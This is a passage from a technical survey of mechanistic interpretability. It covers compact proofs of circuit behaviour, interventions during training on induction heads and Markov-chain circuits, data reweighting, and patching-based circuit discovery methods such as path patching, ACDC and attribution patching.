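They tried this on 151 attention-only transformers with one layer and one head, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head copies the numbers it attends to, and its attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. The table gives averages over the models.

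| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| The split into attention, copying and direct paths | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| The above, plus how attention depends on the size of the number | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, which takes about four million times less computation than the first. Attention takes weighted averages, so if the model is right on the relevant simple sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The third proof goes further by treating all sufficiently small numbers together. It also uses the fact that some terms barely vary with one of their inputs. Without this fact, the guarantee for roughly the same amount of computation drops from 70.2% to 34.9%. Guarantees were also tighter for models that matched the simplified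 account of attention more closely, so the bound depends on the quality of the explanation.

The main obstacle is the accumulation of small errors with no known structure. Suppose a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs. Their sum is typically about 10, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues replaced each of the matrices behind the attention scores with a simple approximation, the actual error remained small, but the worst-case bound on it was orders of magnitude larger, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. Errors can grow this way with every further component, and there may be no short explanation of why they don't in practice. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

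Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare the accounts of group composition. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. A proof based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. A proof based on their own account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks, but 0% for roughly half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The researchers inspected the networks with a bound of 0% and found that many deviated from the proposed circuit. In some, the vector $a$ was not the same for all neurons, and in others some of the pairs $(b, b')$ were missing. All of these networks satisfied the two older neuron-level descriptions, so checking those descriptions alone would have missed the deviations.

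A tight bound that takes little compute to verify is strong evidence for an explanation, because the reduction in compute comes from structure that the explanation identifies. A bound of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation, since whoever translates the explanation into a proof may do it wastefully. The coset account, for example, describes real features of the neurons but still yields a bound of zero.

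### Circuits checked by a solver

Every model in these proofs is tiny. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies a model the size of GPT-2 small, but checks a circuit only on a declared list of prompts, not on all inputs. The task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quote mark, single or double, that opened it. For each property, an automated solver returns either a proof or a counterexample over the listed prompts.

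Somani first tried to extract an exact circuit from the trained model. A circuit with 17 edges was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, so it could not be proved correct. For a similar task with brackets, only a circuit containing all 144 attention heads was right on every new prompt. Somani therefore removed the model's normalization layers and replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short symbolic programs. Somani then retrained only those heads' value and output weights, so the retraining could not create a new route around the programs.

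The final circuit has three edges and runs from the embedding through the first MLP and one of the program heads to the logits. On all 1,280 declared prompts, the solver proved four properties:

- The circuit chooses the same quote mark as a simple reference program.
- Changes to the prompt that are irrelevant to the task don't affect the choice.
- Each edge is necessary, in that removing it changes the choice on some prompts (640 for each edge).
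- The choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final residual stream.

The first of these can be checked without a solver, by running 1,280 prompts. The fourth requires a proof because it covers infinitely many possible changes. The check goes through the prompts one by one, so unlike a compact proof, it doesn't use an understanding of the circuit to save work.

The result is also limited to the rebuilt model. In the original, removing both heads that Somani later replaced left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct, so another route was already sufficient for most of them. That route remains in the rebuilt model. The three-edge circuit can provably do the task on these prompts, and each of its edges is necessary within the circuit, but the full model rarely needs the circuit.

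Two counterexamples show why the declared domain matters. Somani proposed a program that matched a separate quote circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found an input on which the two disagreed. For the rebuilt model, the solver found a short artificial input, outside the 1,280 prompts, on which the verified claim fails.

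## Interventions during training

Most of the interventions described so far act on a finished model. They can test which circuit the model depends on, but not why training produced that circuit instead of another. A theory of how a circuit forms predicts when it will appear, what will delay it, and which of several possible circuits the model will learn. To test such a theory, researchers have to change the training. They have supplied part of a circuit ready-made, slowed the learning of one part, and changed the training data.

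### Clamping parts of an induction head

A common explanation for why induction heads appear abruptly is that the parts of the circuit are of little use without each other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* with a method they call clamping. From the start of training, they held chosen activations at the values those activations would have if their part of the circuit already worked perfectly, and let the rest of the network learn as usual.

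The reasoning is easiest to follow with three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product should equal 1. (Singh and colleagues use vectors.) The loss and the speed at which training changes $a$ are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc).$$

If all three start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of only about 0.01, because $bc$ is 0.01. Both $b$ and $c$ grow just as slowly, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly once all three have grown. If we fix $b$ and $c$ at 1, $a$ starts growing at a rate of 0.9 and the loss falls along a smooth exponential curve. A plateau followed by a drop therefore suggests that several interdependent parts are still forming, while a smooth curve suggests that only one is.

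Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on short sequences. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the model had to give. The researchers drew new labels for every sequence, so the model had to look up the answer within the sequence. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while because the model had learned only to choose between the two labels it had just seen. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99%. Using a single second-layer head, the researchers repeated the training with different parts clamped.

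| Clamped part | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | the whole circuit | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | matching and copying | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | the first-layer step and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
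| The first-layer step and copying | matching | close to exponential |
| The first-layer step and matching | copying | smooth exponential |

The researchers concluded that three subcircuits must form: the previous-token head in the first layer, the induction head's matching, and its copying of the label to the output. Earlier work had focused on matching and often assumed copying was easy.

Splitting the circuit this way also explained why the phase change came later when the researchers used more characters or more labels. With the other parts clamped, more characters slowed matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching. Clamping only the first-layer step would not have separated these effects, because both changes slow the rest of the circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might also delay induction heads in language models, but they didn't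 test this.

The usual alternative is to take checkpoints from an ordinary training run, correct an attention pattern in each one and measure the loss. With this method, copying also seemed to emerge suddenly. In an ordinary run, copying can improve only slowly until the other parts exist, so its own learning curve is never visible.

Clamping has its own complications. Singh and colleagues couldn't simply install finished weights, because networks with different random starting points store the same information in different directions of the residual stream. A first layer from a trained network sped up learning far more if the new network had the same starting point. They clamped activations instead, but their first-layer clamp supplies the current and previous tokens separately, whereas a real first layer adds them together. This makes the remaining task somewhat easier. (The smeared-key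 experiment also supplied the previous token, but by changing the architecture.)

They also used interventions during training to ask why models form more induction heads than they need. In the finished model, removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and that head alone reached 98% accuracy. When they trained networks with only one second-layer head active, every head they tried learned the task, but later than the full network. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning, which ablating the finished model could not have shown.

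### Four circuits for one task

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Cole Gibson, Wenping Cui and Gautam Reddy studied a task on which several circuits compete. They generated $K$ random ten-state Markov chains and trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head and one MLP per layer, to predict the next state in sequences from these chains. A model can predict in four ways, depending on whether it uses single states or pairs of neighbouring states, and whether it recognizes a chain from training or estimates the probabilities from the current sequence.

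| Strategy | Basis of the prediction | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | how often each state has occurred | the first head averages the sequence, and the first MLP converts the average into a prediction |
| 2-Gen | what has followed the current state so far | an induction head that averages over all matches |
| 1-Mem | the training chain that best fits the state frequencies | the first head averages the sequence, and both MLPs retrieve that chain's probabilities |
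| 2-Mem | the training chain that best fits the pairs | the first head and MLP encode each pair, the second head averages the codes, and the second MLP retrieves the probabilities |

Models begin with 1-Gen. If $K$ is small, they move to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, which predicts the training chains well but not new ones. If $K$ is large, they switch abruptly to 2-Gen, which also works on new chains. At intermediate values, they learn 2-Gen first and 2-Mem later. Other researchers had already observed these phases. The new work concerns the circuits behind them and the boundaries between them.

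The 2-Mem circuit needs its first MLP to give each pair of neighbouring states its own code before the second head averages over the sequence. If the first layer only added the codes for the two states, averaging would leave only the frequency of each state.

To find the circuits, Gibson, Cui and Reddy divided the transformer into 23 edges and mean-ablated them one at a time. They built each prototype circuit from the edges whose effect on the output exceeded a threshold, then tested it by ablating all the other edges together. Only the 1-Gen prototype needed no changes. The 2-Gen prototype contained an unnecessary edge between the two MLPs and lacked an important one from the second attention layer to the output. The 1-Mem prototype lacked the same edge to the output, while 2-Mem had an unnecessary edge from the current state to the output. Ablating one edge in an otherwise intact network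 is evidently not a reliable way to predict how much that edge matters when most of the others are ablated too.

The researchers traced the finished circuit for 2-Mem at $K = 32$, but at 64 and 128 they had to add many more edges to recover the model's performance. Another intervention supported the central claim about 2-Mem at all three values of $K$. When they replaced the second head's average with one from a sequence generated by a different chain, the model applied that chain's probabilities to the current state.

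### When the induction head forms

Gibson, Cui and Reddy derived a much smaller network to predict when 2-Gen appears. The ten states are statistically interchangeable, so whole weight matrices reduce to single numbers. Two of the remaining parameters, $\delta$ and $\beta$, dominate the learning. The parameter $\delta$ sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the second layer matches the current state to the copied ones.

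A rough calculation suggests that neither should grow alone, because each helps only if the other is present. A more careful one reveals two weak statistical effects that push both upward. A random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps before, so attending to the previous state helps a little even without matching. Matching also gets some help before $\delta$ has grown, while the first layer is still averaging everything it has seen. At a position just after the current state occurred, this average contains slightly more of that state than usual. The excess at position $i$ is about $1/i$, and the effects add up over the sequence:

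$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

Here $N$ is the sequence length, $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$ is roughly $\log N$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are constants that depend on how the chains are drawn. Since $\beta$ grows faster and the loss drops steeply once it is large enough, the time to form the circuit should be proportional to $N/\log N$. Increasing the number of states from 256 to 1,024 should therefore make the circuit take 3.2 times as long to form, rather than four times. If the model trains on predictions at every position, the time should be proportional to $N/(\log N)^2$, which gives a factor of 2.6.

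They tested the account of $\delta$ by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence in the data, which removes the tendency to return but leaves the longer-range statistics intact. The theory predicts that $\delta$ will then grow with the square of time instead of linearly, and that $\beta$ will grow as before. Both predictions held in the reduced network.

The predicted relation to sequence length also held in a less simplified network, with learned embeddings and attention matrices, as long as it used plain gradient descent and a simple positional bias. The derivation gives the shape of the curve, but the researchers fitted its scale and starting offset. With AdamW, a common training algorithm that rescales gradients, formation time barely depended on length when the model trained on every position. The theory can explain this because the rescaling cancels the factor that depends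 on $N$. The prediction failed with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to position. The transformer that showed the four phases used both AdamW and rotary encoding, so the length formula doesn't apply to the model that motivated it.

### Two thresholds in the number of chains

The boundary between 1-Mem and 2-Gen lay at about $K = 94$. Gibson, Cui and Reddy attribute it to a race. Suppose the model's prediction is a mixture of two subcircuits' predictions,

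$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ if subcircuit $a$ currently predicts better than $b$. The gradients that reach $a$ and $b$ are proportional to $\vartheta$ and $1-\vartheta$ respectively, so an early lead grows even if the other subcircuit would eventually have done better. Memorizing takes longer as the number of chains $K$ increases, but the time to form the induction head hardly depends on $K$. The outcome should therefore vary between runs near the threshold. Of 64 models trained at $K = 94$ from different starting points, some developed 2-Gen early and the others did not develop it within 50,000 steps.

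This mixture is an informal model of the transformer, not derived from its equations, but it predicts that slowing the induction head or speeding up memorization should raise the threshold. Cutting the gradient on previous-state attention to a tenth slowed the induction head without changing what the network computes on any input, and the threshold roughly doubled. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced the sequence sped up memorization, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The gradient experiment is the cleaner test because it changes only how quickly one part learns, and 1-Mem doesn't use that part. Identifying the chain also makes memorization more accurate, so speed may not explain the whole tenfold rise.

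The evidence for the second threshold is much weaker. Above it, 2-Gen should last indefinitely instead of giving way to 2-Mem. No experiment can run long enough to confirm this, so the researchers measured how long 2-Gen lasted at smaller $K$ and fitted a curve of the form $(K_2^* - K)^{-\gamma}$. The fit gave an exponent of about 2 and a threshold of about 7,000. Extrapolating the share of chains that the model memorizes gave a threshold of about 5,000.

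Gibson, Cui and Reddy suspect that the threshold arises because the second MLP can't retrieve that many sets of probabilities. In a stripped-down version of the 2-Mem circuit, removing one hidden layer from the retrieving MLP lowered the threshold about tenfold, while adding one to the encoding MLP hardly changed it. This supports their explanation, but they haven't shown that the same bottleneck sets the threshold in the full transformer.

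### Reweighting data to change a circuit

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, change only the training data, and they choose the changes by measuring a trained model's susceptibilities. A susceptibility is how much some internal property of the model would shift if one kind of example counted slightly more in training. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to a weak influence, such as a magnetic field.

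Susceptibilities can be estimated without retraining. Wang and Murfet let the weights of one attention head vary randomly around their trained values and recorded how the model's overall loss and its loss on a particular token changed together. If disturbing the head harms that token more than the average token, then giving the token more weight in training should constrain the head more tightly. Repeating this for every head and many tokens gives a matrix $\chi$, and for small changes

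$$d\mu = \chi\,dh,$$

where $dh$ lists the changes in the weight of each example and $d\mu$ the resulting changes in the internal properties. Patterning solves the equation in reverse. The researcher chooses the internal change and calculates the smallest change to the data that should produce it.

In a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no MLPs, one component of the matrix linked the induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated phrase. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a multiplier of 2 or 4, they formed earlier and scored higher on prefix matching. Models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads, while ordinary models had one or two.

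Unlike Şahin and colleagues' experiment on repeated pairs, this one had no control that reweighted the same number of other tokens. The intervention also wasn't perfectly targeted, since at a weight of 0 the model's susceptibilities changed for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets too. A model can learn many things besides induction from a repeated phrase, so reweighting it can affect other circuits.

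### Selecting one of two algorithms

A harder test is to choose between algorithms that fit the training data equally well. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses are correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model can therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting (Nested) or by comparing the two counts (Equal-Count). Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

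The theory behind patterning predicts which rule wins from the local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly a solution constrains the weights. A low coefficient means that the weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss. Among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lowest coefficient. Whether ordinary training does the same is a hypothesis. To favour Nested, the researcher should add examples that raise the coefficient of Equal-Count more than that of Nested:

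$$dh \propto \chi^{\text{Equal-Count}} - \chi^{\text{Nested}}.$$

This simple form assumes that the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large. The measurements picked out two kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end, and they should make Nested harder to learn. "Almost equal" strings, such as "))(())", have one pair too many and mostly run in the wrong order, and they should make Equal-Count harder. Both rules reject both kinds, so the added examples don't reveal the intended answer. (Li and colleagues' parity training, by contrast, taught part of one algorithm directly.)

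Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on the omitted strings, where a pure Equal-Count model scores 0 and a pure Nested model scores 1.

| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | towards Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | towards Nested | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and with "almost nested" strings all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The final scores alone would have counted as two successes for the mechanism, but the learning coefficients changed as the theory predicted in only one of the two interventions. "Almost nested" strings raised the coefficient of Nested models and left that of Equal-Count models nearly unchanged. "Almost equal" strings should have raised the coefficient of Equal-Count models, but they lowered both coefficients,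 and lowered Nested's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data was too large a change for an equation that assumes very small ones.

### The same data at different times

Wang and Murfet set the weights before training began and kept them fixed. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that an example's effect depends on when the model sees it. They measure influence, which is how giving one example more weight changes the loss on another. Their theory treats a transition in learning as a shift of probability from one kind of solution, $U$, to another, $V$. The covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$, from which they calculate influence, then includes the term

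$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V}),$$

where the $\pi$s are the probabilities of the two kinds of solution and the $\mu$s the average losses under each. The product $\pi_U\pi_V$ is 0.25 halfway through the transition and 0.09 when one side has 90% of the probability. Influence should therefore tend to peak during the transition, especially between examples on which the two solutions differ most, and it may change sign.

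Experiments on a small linear network that learned the features of animals and plants confirmed this. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, "dog" hindered it from learning "sparrow". Retraining the network without "dog" produced the same reversal. Removing examples briefly had the largest effect at the predicted peak.

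In Pythia language models, Lee and colleagues saw similar reversals between opening and closing brackets, but they estimated these from saved checkpoints. They also retrained a small language model to test a narrower claim, that timing changes the size of the data's effect on a circuit. Giving repeated phrases more weight just as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation significantly more than doing so earlier. The linear network is the only model in which retraining has shown that the same example can first help and then harm.

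Wang and Murfet plan to adjust the data as training proceeds, which would make patterning more precise but require even more computation. Estimating susceptibilities already took so much that they did it for only about 4,000 steps' worth of text, which they repeated for up to 20,000 steps, and the parentheses experiment required 300 trained models. Clamping takes little computation at the scale Singh and colleagues used, where an ordinary run took seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. They estimate that each clamped training step takes about three times as much computation as evaluating a saved checkpoint, so the method would be practical in a large language model only if the isolated subcircuits learned much faster than the whole.

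## Finding components in a pretrained model by patching

Researchers usually can't retrain a pretrained language model to test a theory, and they rarely have a theory that specifies the circuit in detail. They often have only a rough idea of the steps the task requires, so they patch one part of the model after another to look for components that carry out those steps. In the best-known example, indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

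### From a rough algorithm to a set of heads

The starting sketch had three steps: find all the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. It did not specify which heads carry out these steps or how one head signals to another which name to discard.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them, and the average difference was 3.56. To make the corrupted prompts, they put three unrelated names in the same sentences, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar but repeat no name, so they have no single right answer.

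The researchers then worked backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching was too blunt for this, because a patched head can affect the answer through any later head. They therefore introduced path patching, which measures the influence of one sender head on one receiver:

1. Run the model on the original and corrupted prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other head held at its original value. Let the MLPs recompute, and record the input that reaches the receiver.
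3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Because the other heads are frozen in the second step, the sender's change can't reach the receiver through them.

With the final residual stream as the receiver, the three heads that mattered most for the right answer were the Name Mover Heads. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name through each head's OV matrix and then the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

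Next they applied path patching to the Name Movers' queries and found four heads that steer attention away from "John", the subject of the sentence. They called these S-Inhibition Heads. Patching into the values of these heads identified duplicate token heads and induction heads, and patching into the keys of the induction heads identified previous-token heads. The full circuit has 26 heads.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
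|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | attend from the last token to the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | attend in the same way but lower the logit of "Mary" |
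| Backup Name Mover | 8 | take over if the Name Movers are removed |

The S-Inhibition Heads could be sending either the name to avoid or its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences in which the name, the position or both had changed. A simple sum described the results with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t.$$

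Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is reversed. The token signal $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the two names are swapped. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal.

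In this circuit, later heads use an induction head's output at the second "John" as a pointer to where "John" first appeared, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is encoded. This was a surprise because, according to the standard account, the induction head should raise the logit of "went". Knowing what a head does on random repeated text therefore wasn't enough to predict what it does for this task.

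### The drop that did not occur

Removing all three Name Movers reduced performance by only 5% because the backup heads mentioned earlier compensated. Wang and colleagues found these backups by repeating the path patching with the Name Movers ablated. They selected the eight heads with the largest effects among those in no other class.

In the intact model, four of the eight backups behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Part of the recovery after the ablation came from the Negative Name Movers, which lowered the right answer's logit less than before, with one of them beginning to raise it.

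Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, made the model robust to missing heads. They did not test this. The failed prediction was still useful, because a search of the intact model had not identified the backup heads as a group.

### How the circuit scored

The circuit running alone reached 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within about 0.1 of the model's logit difference, so it was more faithful even though it left out heads that affect the answer.

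When the researchers tested completeness by removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit continued to behave like the model and the smaller circuit did not. They then used a greedy search to find the sets whose removal produced the largest gap between circuit and model. The gaps for the 26-head circuit reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The 26-head circuit also passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed only about 1% of the logit difference.

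The circuit also led to the prediction that repeating the right name in a prompt would cause errors, since the model is supposed to find the answer by looking for the name that is not repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John hands something over. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. This is good evidence for the three-step sketch but little evidence about the particular heads, since any mechanism that relies on repetition should produce the same errors.

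The account also leaves out the MLPs. GPT-2 small could still do the task when any one MLP after the first was removed, but not when all of them were removed together. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLP processing that the study does not explain.

### Testing many paths at once

Path patching can also test a claim about a whole set of paths. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, do this by giving each path its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ that each add to the residual stream, the output is

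$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Normally all four copies of $x$ are the same. To test the claim that $f_1$ does not use $f_0$, a researcher sets $x_3$ to a different prompt and leaves the other three unchanged. If the claim is right, the output should not change.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test hypotheses about the induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model. A hypothesis scored 100% if patching left the model's loss unchanged on every token, and 0% if it did no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter. The paths in the textbook account of induction scored 28%. Adding paths through first-layer heads that read the token at the same position raised the score to 49%.

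When tested separately, the additions raised the scores for the values (64% to 86%) and queries (49% to 73%) far more than for the keys (53% to 56%). The keys must therefore carry information from before the preceding token, which fits the earlier finding that these heads also match longer sequences. The score is strict because a loss that is too high on one token can't cancel one that is too low on another. However, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that even a perfect score would only locate the behaviour, without explaining what the paths compute.

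### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its heads, MLPs, input and output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the pruning of edges with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it replaces the value of one incoming edge at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting prediction and the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC deletes the edge permanently.

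ACDC kept 68 edges when tested on the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 edges by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

Other tests went less well, and the results depended heavily on the metric and the corrupted prompts. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. A researcher who doesn't already know the circuit couldn't easily tell which setting to trust. Researchers still have to choose the task and the level of detail beforehand, and work out afterwards what each surviving component does.

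### Estimating the effect from a gradient

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it considers. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly, so multiplying it by the full change in the activation gives a rough prediction of the patch's effect:

$$\hat\Delta_e = (z_{\text{corrupted}} - z_{\text{clean}})^T\, \nabla_e L,$$

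where $z$ is the activation on edge $e$ and $\nabla_e L$ the gradient of the metric $L$ on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the estimates for every edge at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, kept the edges with the largest estimates. This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

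EAP's estimates of the patching effects were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large. The method may have worked because inaccurate estimates can still rank most of the important edges near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

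The formula approximates the change in output as linear. Suppose a head's attention to a token is a logistic function of a score, and the score is 8 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A real patch lowers the attention from 1.00 to 0.50. But the curve is almost flat at a score of 8, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003, and the edge would look unimportant.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found many such misses among queries and keys. They fixed this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. They also found misses where a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the two effects are 1.00 and −0.90, the total is 0.10. A 10% error in the second would make it −0.99 and shrink the estimated total to 0.01. To expose these cases, they recalculated the estimates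 with one layer's gradient removed at a time. They then patched the top candidates to remove false positives. Without estimates to narrow the candidates, patching would be infeasible in a large model. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts:

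$$\text{score}_e = (z_{\text{corrupted}} - z_{\text{clean}})^T\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. This method is called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), and averaging the gradient over five points is usually enough. In the invented example, averaging it at scores of 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8 gives a predicted drop of 0.30, which is still less than the actual drop of 0.50, but the method would no longer miss the edge.

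On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The largest differences were in subject–verb agreement and in naming the category a word belongs to. For subject–verb agreement, EAP scored the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP too low, and its circuits had zero faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges. On indirect object identification, faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6 for both gradient methods when they used the logit difference, while circuits chosen by real patching soon passed 0.8.

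Hanna and colleagues also warn against judging a search by how many components its result shares with a known circuit, because one missing edge can matter more than many shared ones. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit was 0.61 faithful on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit was only 0.2 faithful on the category task.

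### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curve's bend:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla L^T \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. The size of the second term relative to the first also works as a warning. Above about 0.3, the estimate needs correcting. In the invented example the ratio is 4, so the method would flag the edge. A single correction would raise the predicted drop only to 0.013, because the curve hardly bends at a score of 8 either. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.48.

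In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 ranks seventh for indirect object identification by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. A search that kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have lost part of the path to the induction heads. The head's warning ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang describe it as a duplicate token head, but Wang and colleagues had identified it as one of the two previous-token heads.

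The correction doesn't always help. With five steps, the error on the five most important components fell from 19.8% to 3.5% for indirect object identification in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% for factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error on indirect object identification, from 22.3% to 47.5%.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network after the patched component, so they argue that local fixes are incomplete. Their evidence is strongest for MLP neurons, where the local curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature that matters. They did not compare their method with Kramár and colleagues' softmax fix, so it may still work well for queries and keys.

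### What newer searches optimize

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) collects 13 search methods in one library. The table compares the library's six best-tested methods and MechRL, a search based on reinforcement learning.

| Search | How it selects components | Needs corrupted prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | deletes an edge if doing so barely changes the prediction | yes |
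| EAP | gradient at the clean prompt | yes |
| EAP-IG | gradient averaged along a straight line between prompts | yes |
| EAP-GP | gradient averaged along a path adapted to the model | yes |
| IBCircuit | learns a mask that keeps performance while limiting information | no |
| CD-T | splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both forward | no |
| MechRL | learned policy, rewarded for small circuits above a target faithfulness | yes |

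Methods that need no corrupted prompts are useful when a task's prompts have no natural corrupted version. But they give researchers less control, because a well-chosen pair of prompts specifies which difference in behaviour the circuit should explain.

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained one policy on 12 variants of three tasks. The policy started with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest and removed edges in batches. Each removal earned a reward, with a large penalty if faithfulness fell below the target. Without further training, the policy found fairly faithful circuits for seven new tasks, so it had learned something general about pruning.

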